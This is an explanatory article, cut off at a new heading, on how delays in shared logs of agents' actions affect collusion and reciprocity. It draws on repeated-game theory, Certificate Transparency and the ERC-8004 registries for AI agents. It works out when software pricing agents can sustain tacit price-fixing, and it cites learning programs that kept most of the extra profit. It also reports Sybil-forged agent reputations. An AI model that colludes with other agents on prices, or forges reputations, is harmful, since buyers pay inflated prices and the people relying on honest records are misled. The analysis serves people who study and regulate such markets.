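# Reporting Lags in Shared Agent Records: Collusion and Reciprocity under Delayed Monitoring

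## What is a reporting lag in a shared record of agents' behaviour?

A reporting lag is the time between an agent's action and the moment when other agents can read about it in a shared record. A *shared record* here is a log of agents' past actions that many agents can read and, ideally, none can alter unnoticed. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs, and the record may be a credit file, a list of published prices or a blockchain log. Economists analyse such records with the theory of repeated games, in which agents reward and punish one another for earlier actions.

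Suppose software agents buy and sell data-cleaning jobs through a platform. The platform logs every deal, recording the seller, the buyer, the price and whether the work passed inspection. Any agent can read the log, but each deal takes six hours to appear. A buyer that has never met a seller can check its earlier deals and avoid it if it took someone's money last week and delivered nothing. Sellers therefore have a reason to deliver to strangers, even when the sums are too small to take to court. This is called *indirect reciprocity*. Agents help those with a good reputation, so that third parties repay the help.

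The log also lists prices. Suppose four sellers each have costs of 6 a job and want to keep charging 10. If one of them sells at 9, the others can see it in the log and drop their own prices to 6. If the prospect of that response keeps all four at 10, the result is *collusion*, which means keeping prices above the competitive level for the sellers' joint gain, whether by agreement or by tacit understanding. Honest delivery and the high price both depend on the expected reaction of agents who read the log, and in both cases that reaction comes six hours late.

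### The basic concepts

In a *repeated game*, agents play the same interaction more than once, so they can respond to each other's earlier choices. Each round is called a period. Suppose two sellers could each earn 50 an hour by both charging the monopoly price. If they competed for only one hour, each would do better to undercut the other by a cent and earn nearly 100. If they compete for many hours, a seller that undercuts risks losing the 50 it could have earned in each later hour.

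The value of those later 50s depends on the *discount factor*, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. At δ = 0.9, 50 in the next hour counts as 45 now, and 50 in the hour after that counts as 40.5. An endless stream of 50s starting now adds up to 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500. The discount factor is lower when the interest rate is higher or the relationship is more likely to end. Interest hardly matters over an hour, but if a seller has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the platform each hour, its δ is about 0.9. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2013) follows the usual practice of multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ, which gives (1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …), where g₀, g₁ and so on are the payoffs in successive periods. This converts the total into an average per period (here 500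 × 0.1 = 50), so that payoffs can be compared between patient and impatient agents.

A *deviation* is a departure from agreed or expected conduct for private gain, such as cutting the price by a cent. An agent following a *trigger strategy* cooperates until it sees a deviation and then punishes. Suppose both sellers follow the rule "charge the monopoly price until someone undercuts, then sell at cost for ever". A seller who undercuts gets about 100 once and nothing afterwards, while one who keeps to the monopoly price gets a stream of 50s, worth 500 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.4 that stream is worth only 83, so the seller undercuts. The two options are worth the same at δ = 1/2.

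All this assumes that the other seller sees the price cut. Agents have *perfect monitoring* if they see one another's actions exactly, and *imperfect monitoring* if they see only noisy signals of them. These signals may be public, so that all agents see the same ones, or private to each agent. Suppose a seller cannot see its rival's price and knows only its own sales, which are bad in one hour out of ten when the rival is honest and in nine out of ten when the rival undercuts. If the seller initially put the chance of undercutting at one in twenty, it should raise that to about one in three after a bad hour (0.045/0.14). Even if the rival never undercut, a trigger strategy that punished every bad hour would start a price war after ten hours on average.

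*Folk theorems* show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually acceptable outcome. As Fudenberg and colleagues recount, economists first proved them for perfect monitoring, then extended them to noisy public signals and finally to noisy private ones, roughly on the condition that the signals are informative enough to identify deviations statistically. The outcome only has to be acceptable to the players, who do not usually include the buyers paying a cartel's price.

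### Two games

In the first game, n sellers of an identical good compete on price. Buyers choose the lowest price, and sellers who tie for it split the sales equally. At the competitive price, which equals unit cost, nobody earns a profit. At the monopoly price the sellers together earn π per period, or π/n each, and a seller who undercuts slightly takes almost all of π until the others respond. If they respond in the next period by selling at cost forever, keeping to the monopoly price is at least as profitable as undercutting when (π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, that is, when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum is 1/2 for two sellers, 3/4 for four and 0.9 for ten.

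The donation game is the standard model of help between strangers. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Suppose every agent acts once per period as a donor and once as a recipient, each time with a partner it will not meet again. With c = 1 and b = 3, everyone gains 2 per period if everyone gives. An agent that refuses saves 1, and its victim has no later chance to retaliate, so any punishment has to come from agents who read of the refusal in the record and withhold their own help. If they withhold it permanently from the next period on, the refusing agent gains c once and loses b − c in every later period, since it no longer receives b but also has no reason to keep giving. Giving is at least as good as refusing if δ ≥ c/b, which is 1/3 here. The calculation assumes that readers can tell an agent who refused an outcast from one who refused an honest partner,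 which is not guaranteed.

Sellers who start a price war give up their own profits to punish a cheat, whereas a donor who refuses to help one saves the cost of helping. Cooperation among donors is also in the public interest, because each gift creates b − c of value, whereas the cartel's profit is taken from buyers.

### Four things called "delay"

With a *fixed reporting lag*, every action appears in the record K extra periods late, and everyone knows K. In the ordinary repeated game, K = 0, so agents can read this period's actions before they choose their next ones.

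*Batching* means holding back the entries of several periods and releasing them together. If agents deal daily and the platform publishes the week's deals every Sunday night, Monday's deal waits six extra days and Sunday's waits none, so an agent planning to cheat would do it on Monday. Everyone receives the batch at the same moment, so the delay gives no agent information that the others lack. Fudenberg and colleagues make this point about the batched signals that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce studied in 1991.

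A *random lag* varies from one action to the next. It is also a *private lag* when one agent knows its length and the others do not. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of two friends who live far apart and send each other gifts by post. The postmark dates each parcel, but neither friend can tell what has already reached the other, and some parcels may never arrive. A friend who has received nothing this month cannot conclude that nothing was sent, or be sure that the other expects a complaint.

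People also use "delay" to describe limits on how often an agent may change its own action. If sellers may reprice only once a day, a rival may see a price cut within seconds but be unable to respond until the next day. For the deviator, this resembles a reporting lag, except that the deviator must also keep its low price until its next turn. If all sellers reprice at the same moment, the limit is equivalent to making the period a day long, with K = 0 and a lower discount factor, so an hourly δ of 0.99 becomes a daily δ of about 0.79.

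The effect of a fixed lag depends on the *response time* k, the number of periods in which a deviator profits before anyone can react. The response time is one period longer than the lag, k = K + 1, because the deviator profits in the period of the deviation even when the record has no lag. Fudenberg and colleagues use the same timing, so a player who observes period-t play with lag L can respond in period t + L + 1 at the earliest.

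If the agents on the platform in the opening example set their terms every hour on the hour, a deal struck at noon becomes readable at six in the evening, just in time for the decisions made then. A deviator therefore has six periods before the others can respond, instead of one, so k = 6 and K = 5. In general, k is the delay in clock time divided by the interval between decisions, rounded up, and never less than 1. If the same agents dealt only once a day, the six-hour delay would give K = 0 and make no difference. The strategic effect of a delay therefore depends on both its length and how often the agents act.

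### Real logs and the delays they allow

Logs like this already exist, and people who write guidance for AI agents want more of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of auditability. Under this principle, deployers should keep tamper-evident logs of what an agent did, and whoever runs the orchestration layer of a multi-agent system should keep the audit trails coherent across organisations. "Authorised parties" would have access to the logs, but these need not include the other agents.

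The most precisely documented case is Certificate Transparency, which does not involve AI agents. Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and occasionally they issue certificates they should not have. Certificate Transparency is a system of public, append-only logs in which anyone can look for such certificates. Each log is a Merkle tree, a structure of cryptographic fingerprints that lets a reader check that a newer version of the log contains all of an older one. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the system's second version, requires a log to return a signed receipt for each certificate it accepts and to add the entry within a fixed time, the Maximum Merge Delay. This bounds the lag, but the specification sets no limit on how long the delay may be, to allow experiments. A log may also batch entries, adding several before it signs a new summary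 of its contents. It must cap the number of summaries per delay period, because a fresh summary for every query could be used to track individual readers.

Browser makers can be stricter. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* for Chrome allows a merge delay of at most one minute for logs built to a newer specification, static-ct-api. Joe DeBlasio of Google, thinking aloud in a 2024 discussion, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs in Chrome*, liked short delays because they limit how many entries could go missing if a log suddenly stopped publishing. Deterrence was apparently not the main reason for them.

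Even a precise figure for the lag leaves some doubt about when the lag ends. Joyce (2018), in *Maximum Merge Delay*, complained that the first version of the specification was not entirely consistent about what must have happened by the end of the delay. Laurie and colleagues settle this by requiring that the entry be in its place in the tree and that the log have signed the new root. Website owners then query the logs at intervals they choose, which lengthens the response time beyond anything in the specification. The specification also doesn't cover what they do about a bad certificate. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same log structure to the actions of AI agents.

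ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is closer to the opening example. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed in *ERC-8004* three public registries for AI agents that deal with one another across organisations: one for identities, one for clients' feedback and one for independent checks of an agent's work. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that by 13 May it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains. Revoking a rating flags the entry but does not delete it.

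The shortest practical delay in this system is the wait for the next block of transactions. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, reports 2,298 blocks in about 7.7 hours, or 12 seconds a block. An interim version, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, required a permission for feedback, which the rated agent signed and which expired on a set date, but the contracts that Xiong and colleagues examined require no permission and set no deadline. A client can post its rating within a minute, a month later or never, and only the client knows how long it waited. The lag is therefore private, in the terms used above, and has no upper bound.

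Independent checks take longer by design, and the time allowed for them could delay a record by many hours. In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8004*, a builder of a verification service called AgentChain describes a 24-hour window, extended to 48 hours when the network is congested, in which anyone can challenge a result before the service writes it to the registries. This is the builder's own account of an adapter on a test network, and Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry in live use by May 2026.

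| Source of delay | Delay | k, one decision per second | k, one per hour | k, one per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 feedback, posted at once | up to about 12 seconds | up to 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Certificate log under Chrome's newer rule | up to 1 minute | up to 60 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentChain's challenge window | 24 to 48 hours | 86,400 to 172,800 | 24 to 48 | 1 to 2 |

The entries can still be false. An ERC-8004 rating is a client's opinion, and Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable Sybils, meaning multiple accounts secretly run together by one controller. Forging a reputation cost a few cents at most. Agents who rely on such a record therefore have far from perfect monitoring, however quickly the entries arrive. The study also found 730 records on one of the blockchains that give a revenue figure instead of a rating. A cartel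 would want a similar figure to check whether a member was selling more than its share.

### Two opposed intuitions

A reporting lag seems to weaken the threat of punishment. The longer a cheat can profit before anyone reacts, and the more distant the punishment, the less a seller who undercuts or a donor who refuses should have to fear. If so, a platform worried about price-fixing could slow down its log, though this would also undermine some honest dealing.

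The opposite intuition is that a slower log might, under some conditions, make a cartel more stable, because waiting can let sellers judge each other on better evidence. A seller who knows only its own sales can infer little from one bad hour, and if it reacted to each one immediately, it would start a price war about every ten hours even with an honest rival. If it waited and looked at ten hours together, it would expect about one bad hour from an honest rival and about nine from a cheat, so it would hardly ever confuse the two.

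## How much does a fixed lag weaken the threat of punishment?

If monitoring is perfect and the lag is fixed, the record is always accurate but arrives late. Waiting gives agents no better evidence, so only the first of the two intuitions applies, and the lag helps the cheater. How much it helps depends on three payoffs and the discount factor.

### The general condition

Let v be an agent's payoff per period when it complies, g its payoff while it deviates and nobody has yet reacted, and p its payoff once the others punish it, with g > v > p. Complying for ever is worth v/(1 − δ). An agent that deviates once should carry on until the others find out, because the first deviation already ensures the punishment and further ones bring more profit. It therefore earns g for k periods and p in every period after that. The first part is worth g(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), and the second, which starts k periods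 from now, is worth δ^k·p/(1 − δ). Multiplying everything by 1 − δ, complying is at least as good when

v ≥ (1 − δ^k)g + δ^k·p,

which rearranges to

**δ^k ≥ (g − v)/(g − p).**

The right-hand side is the gain from cheating, g − v, divided by the drop from the cheating payoff to the punishment payoff, g − p, and it doesn't depend on the delay. The left-hand side is the weight an agent puts on the period in which punishment begins. This weight shrinks with every period of lag, so a lag has the same effect as impatience. An agent with δ = 0.9 that expects punishment after six periods makes the same choice as one with δ = 0.53 that expects it after one, since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

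The formula assumes that sellers can learn of a deviation only through the record, which is often false. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission's competition department, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out that when demand is stable, a firm can detect undercutting from its own sales. On the job platform with the six-hour log, a seller whose orders suddenly stop at noon may be able to work out why before six. If orders stop only when a rival cheats, k is 1 however slow the log is. The thresholds below apply to sellers who cannot draw that inference, for instance because their orders fluctuate even when nobody cheats.

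### Sellers of identical goods

For n sellers of an identical good, g is the whole monopoly profit π, v is π/n and p is zero. The condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is the ordinary game's threshold with δ^k in place of δ. The longest response time that still sustains collusion is therefore ln(1 − 1/n)/ln δ, rounded down to a whole number of periods.

| Sellers | Required δ^k | Longest k at δ = 0.9 | Longest k at δ = 0.99 | Longest k at δ = 0.999 |
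|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 | 68 | 692 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 28 | 287 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 10 | 105 |

The lag K is one less than k, so at δ = 0.99 two sellers can sustain collusion with a record up to 67 periods late, and ten sellers with one up to 9 periods late. Ivaldi and colleagues give two reasons why large cartels are fragile. A member with a small share can capture more of the market by undercutting, and it has less collusive profit to lose afterwards.

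The platform's four sellers set prices every hour and face a response time of 6. If each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any hour, δ is 0.9 and the six-hour lag breaks up a cartel that would have survived with an immediate log. If the chance is one in a hundred, the cartel holds with or without the lag. The effect of a six-hour lag therefore depends on how long the sellers expect to keep meeting.

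A permanent price war at cost reduces a cheating seller's profit to zero, and no punishment can push it lower because a seller can always refuse to sell at a loss. So no other punishment can sustain an equal split of the monopoly profit when the delay is longer than the limit in the table.

Limits on how often sellers can reprice lead to the same threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the two-seller condition above with T in place of k, δ ≥ (1/2)^(1/T), both for two firms that fix their prices for T periods at a time and for two that compete only every T periods.

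### A market where buyers have favourites

Few real products are identical, and most simulations of pricing algorithms don't assume that they are. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a duopoly with *logit demand*, in which a price cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them. If the sellers charge P₁ and P₂, the share of potential buyers who choose seller 1 is

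e^((a − P₁)/μ) / [e^((a − P₁)/μ) + e^((a − P₂)/μ) + 1].

Here a is the quality of each product, and μ measures how much buyers' tastes differ. When μ is smaller, buyers switch more readily for a lower price. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. Calvano and colleagues set a = 2, unit cost c = 1, μ = 0.25 and δ = 0.95. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) starts from the same values, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) also studies a logit duopoly.

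The profits, prices and delay limits that follow are own arithmetic from this formula. In the competitive equilibrium both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.2229 per period. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, each earns 0.3375. Against a rival at that price, the best deviation is to charge about 1.66, which raises the deviator's market share from 36% to 62% and its profit to 0.4117. If the punishment is a permanent return to the competitive equilibrium, the threshold is

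(0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40% for the same strategy, which is a useful check. Since 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.397 and 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.377, the monopoly price holds for response times of up to 18 periods. Tadigotla's sellers see rival prices that are at most four periods old, well within that limit.

Two sellers of identical goods with δ = 0.95 could sustain collusion with a lag of only 13 periods. Product differentiation of this kind reduces the temptation to cheat, because a cheat cannot take the whole market, but it also softens the punishment, because competing sellers still make a profit. Ivaldi and colleagues consider the overall effect ambiguous. With these parameters, the smaller temptation matters more.

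The sellers could threaten a punishment harsher than ordinary competition, such as pricing below cost for a time. This would lower p and so raise the limit, but even if a cheat earned nothing from then on, the threshold would be 0.0742/0.4117 ≈ 0.18 and the limit 33 periods. The punishers would also have to be willing to lose money carrying out the threat. Ciarreta and Gutiérrez-Hita, in *Collusion sustainability with optimal punishments and detection lags*, study firms that choose quantities instead of prices and find that optimal punishments fail to restore cooperation as the lag grows.

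### Sudden collapse and gradual retreat

The two markets differ in what happens just beyond the limit. With identical goods, the four sellers on the platform could not sustain collusion by charging 8 instead of 10. A lower price reduces the profit a cheat can gain and the profit it stands to lose in the same proportion, so the ratio (g − v)/(g − p) remains 1 − 1/n at every price above cost. One extra period of lag can therefore take the sellers from the monopoly price to no profit at all. Ivaldi and colleagues note that this all-or-nothing outcome is peculiar to the simple model.

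If the lag is too long to sustain a high collusive price, sellers of differentiated goods can collude at a lower one. In the competitive equilibrium, each seller already charges its best price given the other's, so if both charge slightly more, undercutting gains very little. In the logit market, a common price of 1.55 earns each seller 0.031 more per period than competition does, and undercutting would add at most 0.002 to that. At 1.65, each seller earns 0.066 more than under competition, and undercutting would add up to 0.010. The benefit of colluding roughly doubles between the two prices, while the gain from undercutting grows fivefold. For small increases above the competitive price, the benefit of colluding grows in proportion to the increase and the gain from undercutting grows in proportion to its square, so the sellers can always sustain some small increase, however long the fixed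 lag.

The table gives the highest common price that two sellers can sustain at δ = 0.95 by threatening to return to competition. The last column shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly they keep.

| Response time k | Two sellers of identical goods | Two logit sellers | Logit sellers' share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | monopoly price | 1.92 | 100% |
| 18 | unit cost | 1.92 | 100% |
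| 30 | unit cost | 1.75 | 81% |
| 40 | unit cost | 1.64 | 56% |
| 60 | unit cost | 1.53 | 22% |

A regulator who lengthened the delay from 18 periods to 30 would have ended "full collusion" in the technical sense, but the sellers would have kept four-fifths of the benefit. Thresholds for the monopoly price are therefore a poor guide to how much buyers are harmed when products are differentiated.

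These are limits on what sellers could sustain, and actual sellers may fall well short. Calvano and colleagues trained simple learning programs to set prices in this market and varied the discount factor without adding a lag. The programs' share of the extra profit fell smoothly, from over 80% at δ = 0.95 to 16% at δ = 0.35. In theory, sellers could still sustain a price of about 1.89 and earn 99% of the extra profit at δ = 0.35. The decline was gradual, as the reasoning above suggests, but it began at a much higher δ than in theory. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise warn that theory can show which collusive outcomes are possible in an industry, but not which, if any, will occur.

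### Splitting one delayed game into several prompt ones

The argument so far assumes accurate data and uses a single crude strategy. Fudenberg and colleagues show that replacing δ with δ^k also works much more widely, provided everyone knows an upper bound K on the lag. Their proof divides time into K + 1 interleaved games, which they call threads.

On the platform, K is 5, so there are six threads. One consists of the decisions made each day at noon, 6 p.m., midnight and 6 a.m., and the next consists of those made at 1 p.m., 7 p.m., 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. When the sellers set their prices at 6 p.m., they have all read what happened at noon, and they respond only to that and to earlier turns of the same thread. Each thread is therefore an ordinary repeated game without a lag, except that its turns are six hours apart. The payoffs in successive turns have weights 1, δ⁶, δ¹² and so on, so the thread's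 effective discount factor is δ⁶, or δ^(K+1) in general.

The threshold follows directly. Suppose that agents can sustain some outcome without a lag whenever their discount factor exceeds d. With the lag, they can sustain it in every thread when δ^(K+1) > d, which means

δ > d^(1/(K+1)).

For the four sellers, d is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.75^(1/6) ≈ 0.953. Their average payoff per period is the same as without the lag, because every thread yields that average.

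This is also the threshold from the trigger-strategy calculation, although the punishments look different. With threads, a seller that undercuts at noon starts a price war only in the noon thread, which recurs every six hours, and prices in the other hours don't change. The seller could cheat in all six threads, but it would face the same comparison of gain and loss in each. The construction proves what is possible, but a real cartel probably wouldn't run a price war every sixth hour, so a platform operator is unlikely to see this pattern in the data.

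The theorem is valuable because it is general. Fudenberg and colleagues place no restriction on the signals the agents receive, which may be noisy or private. The lag may also vary, as long as it never exceeds K, because the agents delay their response to anything that arrives early. The theorem shows that outcomes sustainable without a lag remain sustainable for sufficiently patient agents, but it doesn't rule out other strategies that would do better at a given δ. It also no longer applies if some entries may take longer than any agreed bound, however far apart the agents space the threads.

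### When some agents see sooner than others

A common record gives every reader the same delay, but some agents may also watch each other directly. Kinateder (2009), in *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games*, allows each pair of players to have its own fixed delay. Every player eventually sees every action without error and knows all the delays.

Kinateder's main example has three players who each choose to cooperate or defect. All earn 3 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. A lone defector earns 4, while the other two earn 0. If exactly two defect, each defector earns 2. Players follow a trigger strategy with permanent punishment. With immediate observation, this strategy sustains cooperation when δ ≥ 1/3, which follows from the general formula with v = 3, g = 4 and p = 1.

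Suppose that players 1 and 3 see each other's actions one period late, while player 2 sees both players' actions, and they see player 2's, without delay. If player 1 defects, player 2 reacts in the next period and player 3 reacts one period after that. Player 1 therefore earns 4, then 2, then 1 in every later period. Cooperation earns 3 every period, so it is at least as good as defection when 2δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.414. If all three players saw one another's actions one period late, player 1 would earn 4 twice before dropping to 1, and the threshold would be √(1/3) ≈ 0.577.

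The difference between uniform and uneven delays grows with their length. Kinateder shows that as long as somebody sees each player's action at once, the threshold in this game never exceeds 1/2, however long the other players take to find out. This is because Player 2's reaction alone cuts the cheat's payoff from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. With a uniform delay, nobody reacts early, and the threshold approaches 1 as the delay grows.

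The same logic suggests that one well-informed rival could police a cartel selling identical goods. If a single seller sees the price cut and undercuts it, the cheat loses its customers, whatever the other sellers know. Delaying the public log would then have little effect on the cartel unless the operator also closed the faster channel that this rival uses. This is an inference from the price game, and it leaves open how the sellers who rely on the log would work out which of the two cut its price first.

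In many games, one agent can't start the punishment alone, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff or requires everyone to act together. For these games, Kinateder builds a strategy in which the players carry on as agreed until the news has reached all of them, then punish the deviator together, and afterwards compensate the punishers for their losses. The longest delay between any pair of players sets the timing. If such a strategy works under one pattern of delays, it also works under another at the same discount factors only if the longest delay is no greater. The slowest observer therefore matters most when punishment has to be collective, whereas the quickest matters most when a single agent can spoil the deviator's gain.

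Kinateder also proves a folk theorem for this setting, although at intermediate discount factors the delays can rule out some outcomes that immediate observation would allow. The journal version, *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013), adds an example in which efficiency improves when players use their private information.

### From periods to calendar time

Counting in periods can make a delay look more important than it is. If r is the yearly interest rate, compounded continuously, a payoff that arrives after D years has weight e^(−rD). Putting this in place of δ^k gives the longest delay that sellers of identical goods can bear:

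**D = ln(n/(n − 1))/r.**

The length of a period does not affect the longest delay at which sellers can sustain collusion, except that the response still has to wait for the next decision after the entry appears. At 5% interest a year, and with no other reason to discount the future, that limit is about 14 years for two sellers, 5.8 years for four, 2.1 years for ten, and about 73 days for a hundred. A log that is six hours or six weeks late would therefore not prevent collusion in any of these groups.

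Ivaldi and colleagues write that even detailed information may not help a cartel if it arrives only after a long delay. This is right in principle, but if interest is the only reason for impatience, the delay must last years to have that effect on any cartel of ordinary size. The discount factors in simulations also need to be converted into calendar time. At 5% interest, δ = 0.95 corresponds to a period of about a year, so the 18-period limit in the logit market is more than 18 years. Treating those periods as days assumes another reason for impatience, such as a one-in-twenty chance each day that the sellers will never meet again.

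A chance that the relationship will end can make even a short lag matter. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if a newcomer may drive the existing firms out of the market with probability ρ per period, the firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 − ρ)δ. Demand growth of γ per period raises the factor to (1 + γ)δ. The calendar-time formula therefore adds the yearly rate at which relationships end to r and subtracts the growth rate. When relationships are short, interest has little effect, and the longest delay that collusion can survive is a fixed fraction of the time the sellers expect to keep meeting: 69% for two sellers, 29% for four and 11% for ten. Ten sellers who expect to share a market for another month can therefore sustain collusion with a delay of up to about three days.

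Sales may also come in large lumps. Suppose that an unexpected order arrives that is worth M years of the sellers' normal sales. A cheat can take the whole order at once and then the whole market until the others respond, so the condition tightens to

e^(−rD) ≥ (1 − 1/n)(1 + rM).

For ten sellers at 5% interest, an order worth one year's sales cuts the longest delay that collusion can survive from 2.1 years to about 1.1. An order worth two years' sales cuts it to about ten weeks. If the order is worth more than 2.2 years' sales, one of the sellers will undercut even if the others see it immediately. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the United States government deliberately buys vaccines in bulk to undo collusion. Bulk buying makes each auction worth more and delays the next chance to retaliate.

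Noisy monitoring also makes collusion harder to sustain. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues work through, two firms see only their own sales, and demand sometimes vanishes, so price wars break out even when neither firm has cheated. This makes colluding less valuable and gives a firm less to lose by cheating. If demand vanishes with probability m in each period, and a firm responds to a period without sales by starting a permanent price war, collusion requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − m)). At m = 0.4 the threshold is 0.83, compared with 0.5 when demand never vanishes. If the sales figures also arrived late, and the firms used the threads of Fudenberg and colleagues without pooling evidence from several periods, the longest response time that sustained collusion at δ = 0.99 would be 18 periods instead of 68. If demand vanished more than half the time, the firms could not sustain collusion even with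 immediate figures.

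## What if the lag is random, or differs from one agent to another?

With a fixed lag, a seller that reads about a price cut knows that all the others are reading about it at the same time. If the lag is random and private, the seller doesn't know whether the others have seen the entry yet, so it can't tell when they will react or how they will interpret its own reaction.

Suppose three sellers, A, B and C, have agreed to charge 10 for a job that costs each of them 6. If anyone undercuts, all three must sell at 6 for 24 hours and then return to 10. On Monday at noon, A sells at 9. If the log is six hours late for everyone, B and C both see the sale at 6 p.m., drop their prices together, and raise them together at 6 p.m. on Tuesday.

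Suppose each entry reaches each seller after a different, unpredictable delay. B reads about A's cut at 1 p.m. and drops to 6. At 3 p.m. C reads about B's new price, but the entry about A hasn't reached C yet. C therefore thinks B broke the agreement and starts its own 24 hours at 6. B returns to 10 at 1 p.m. on Tuesday and later reads that C was still selling at 6 at 2 p.m. This looks to B like a new deviation, so B starts another price war. B could have avoided the confusion by waiting until C had read about A's cut, but if the delay has no upper limit, B can't know how long to wait.

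### Why entries need dates

Once the entry about A arrives, C can work out what happened if the entry shows when the sale took place. Fudenberg and colleagues assume such timestamps throughout their work on random lags. They point out that if the expected conduct changes over time, it isn't clear how players would interpret undated reports.

Even a very small uncertainty about timing can prevent *common knowledge*, in which both sides know something, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, describe a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, sent at a time the receiver doesn't know. After two seconds the sender is sure that the message has arrived. But the receiver may have only just got it, and may think it took one second, in which case the sender would not yet be sure. Each further level of "I know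 that you know" takes more time, so the two never reach common knowledge. Halpern and Moses discovered this problem in 1990. It disappears if messages are timestamped and clocks agree perfectly.

Steiner and Stewart (2010), in *Communication, Timing, and Common Learning*, show that this can affect what people do. In their example, two agents may invest in a project that pays only if conditions are good and both invest. Agent 2 knows the conditions from the start, and agent 1 learns them at a random time. If they never communicate, after a long enough wait each can be almost certain that both know, and they can invest. Suppose instead that agent 1 sends a single undated note as soon as it learns the conditions, and the note takes one or two periods to arrive. If the investment is risky enough, the agents never become confident enough to invest. Each suspects that the other got its information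 later than it really did, and the chain of suspicions leads back to the possibility that agent 1 has learned nothing. Dated messages avoid this failure as long as the exchange is certain to end eventually.

### Waiting until nearly everyone has heard

Agents that follow a *delayed-response strategy* wait to react to an event until everyone has probably heard about it. Threads alone are enough only if the lag has an upper bound. Otherwise, the agents have to make late entries rare and choose strategies that still work when an entry is late.

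Suppose half of the outstanding entries arrive each hour, and one entry in a hundred never arrives. The table shows what a reader gains and loses by waiting longer.

| Hours waited | Entries still missing | Weight on the next turn, hourly δ = 0.99 | Weight on the next turn, hourly δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.82 | 0.12 |

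Waiting longer can't reduce the share of missing reports below the 1% that never arrive. The theorems of Fudenberg and colleagues therefore allow lags of any length but require the chance that a report never arrives to be small.

One of their two main theorems shows that the folk theorem still holds for two players who exchange no messages, as long as each player's information about the other's action is almost always correct if it arrives.

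The hard part of the proof is handling news that arrives after the players have moved on. A player who receives a month-old entry today might change its mind about what the other player believes, and so about what the other will do next. Fudenberg and colleagues solve this by adapting a construction that Hörner and Olszewski published in 2006, which divides play into blocks. At the start of each block, a player's strategy is its best reply whatever the other player has seen, so old news no longer affects its choice. The method doesn't extend to three or more players, and it isn't known whether the theorem does, so we can't apply it to the three sellers above.

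The other theorem covers any number of players but requires them to communicate. The signals are noisy and public. A job's inspection result, for example, is the same for everyone but reaches each player at a different time. After the waiting period, each player announces what it has seen, or that it has seen nothing. These announcements arrive immediately and are *cheap talk*, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify them. If two players announce different results, or if nobody has seen anything, all players return permanently to what they would do in a single encounter, such as pricing at the competitive level.

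A player who lies about a signal is likely to contradict someone who has seen it. A player who has seen no signal may be tempted to make one up, in case nobody else has seen it either and cooperation is about to collapse. It will be honest only if it is confident that somebody else has seen the signal, so the theorem requires that players rarely all miss the same one. Suppose three readers share a log, and each independently misses 1% of entries. If the log also loses 1% of entries for everyone, then when one reader lacks an entry, the chance that nobody has it is about one half. If the log loses only one entry in 10,000, that chance is about 1%. Fudenberg and colleagues believe that a different construction would work if the lags were strongly correlated, but they don't prove it.

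This theorem also requires signals that distinguish one player's deviations from another's, and it covers only outcomes that everyone prefers to the single-encounter equilibrium. It still holds if the announcements arrive late, as long as their delay has an upper bound. Fudenberg and colleagues don't know whether it holds without that bound.

### How much do these theorems promise?

The theorems show that random, private lags needn't prevent cooperation among sufficiently patient players. They don't establish how patient the players must be, or how much they lose if they are less patient.

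The threat of permanent collapse in the theorem with announcements can lower the average payoff. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per turn, collapse is worth 0, and cooperation collapses after any turn in which nobody has seen the signal, which happens 1% of the time. The average payoff is then (1 − δ)/(1 − 0.99δ), where δ is the discount factor from one turn to the next. This is 0.92 at δ = 0.9 but only 0.50 at δ = 0.99, because more patient players care more about the time after the collapse. Fudenberg and colleagues avoid this loss by spacing the turns further apart when players are more patient, which keeps the discount factor between turns moderate.

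The theorems also assume that the distribution of lags stays the same as players become more patient. The results are expected to hold if longer lags become somewhat more likely as patience grows, but how fast that increase can be is unknown. Software agents that simply act more often therefore don't gain the kind of patience the theorems need, because the same delay then spans more periods. The theorems also assume that lags are independent from one period to the next, so they don't cover an outage that delays a whole day's entries.

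### Short lags and a single long-lived player

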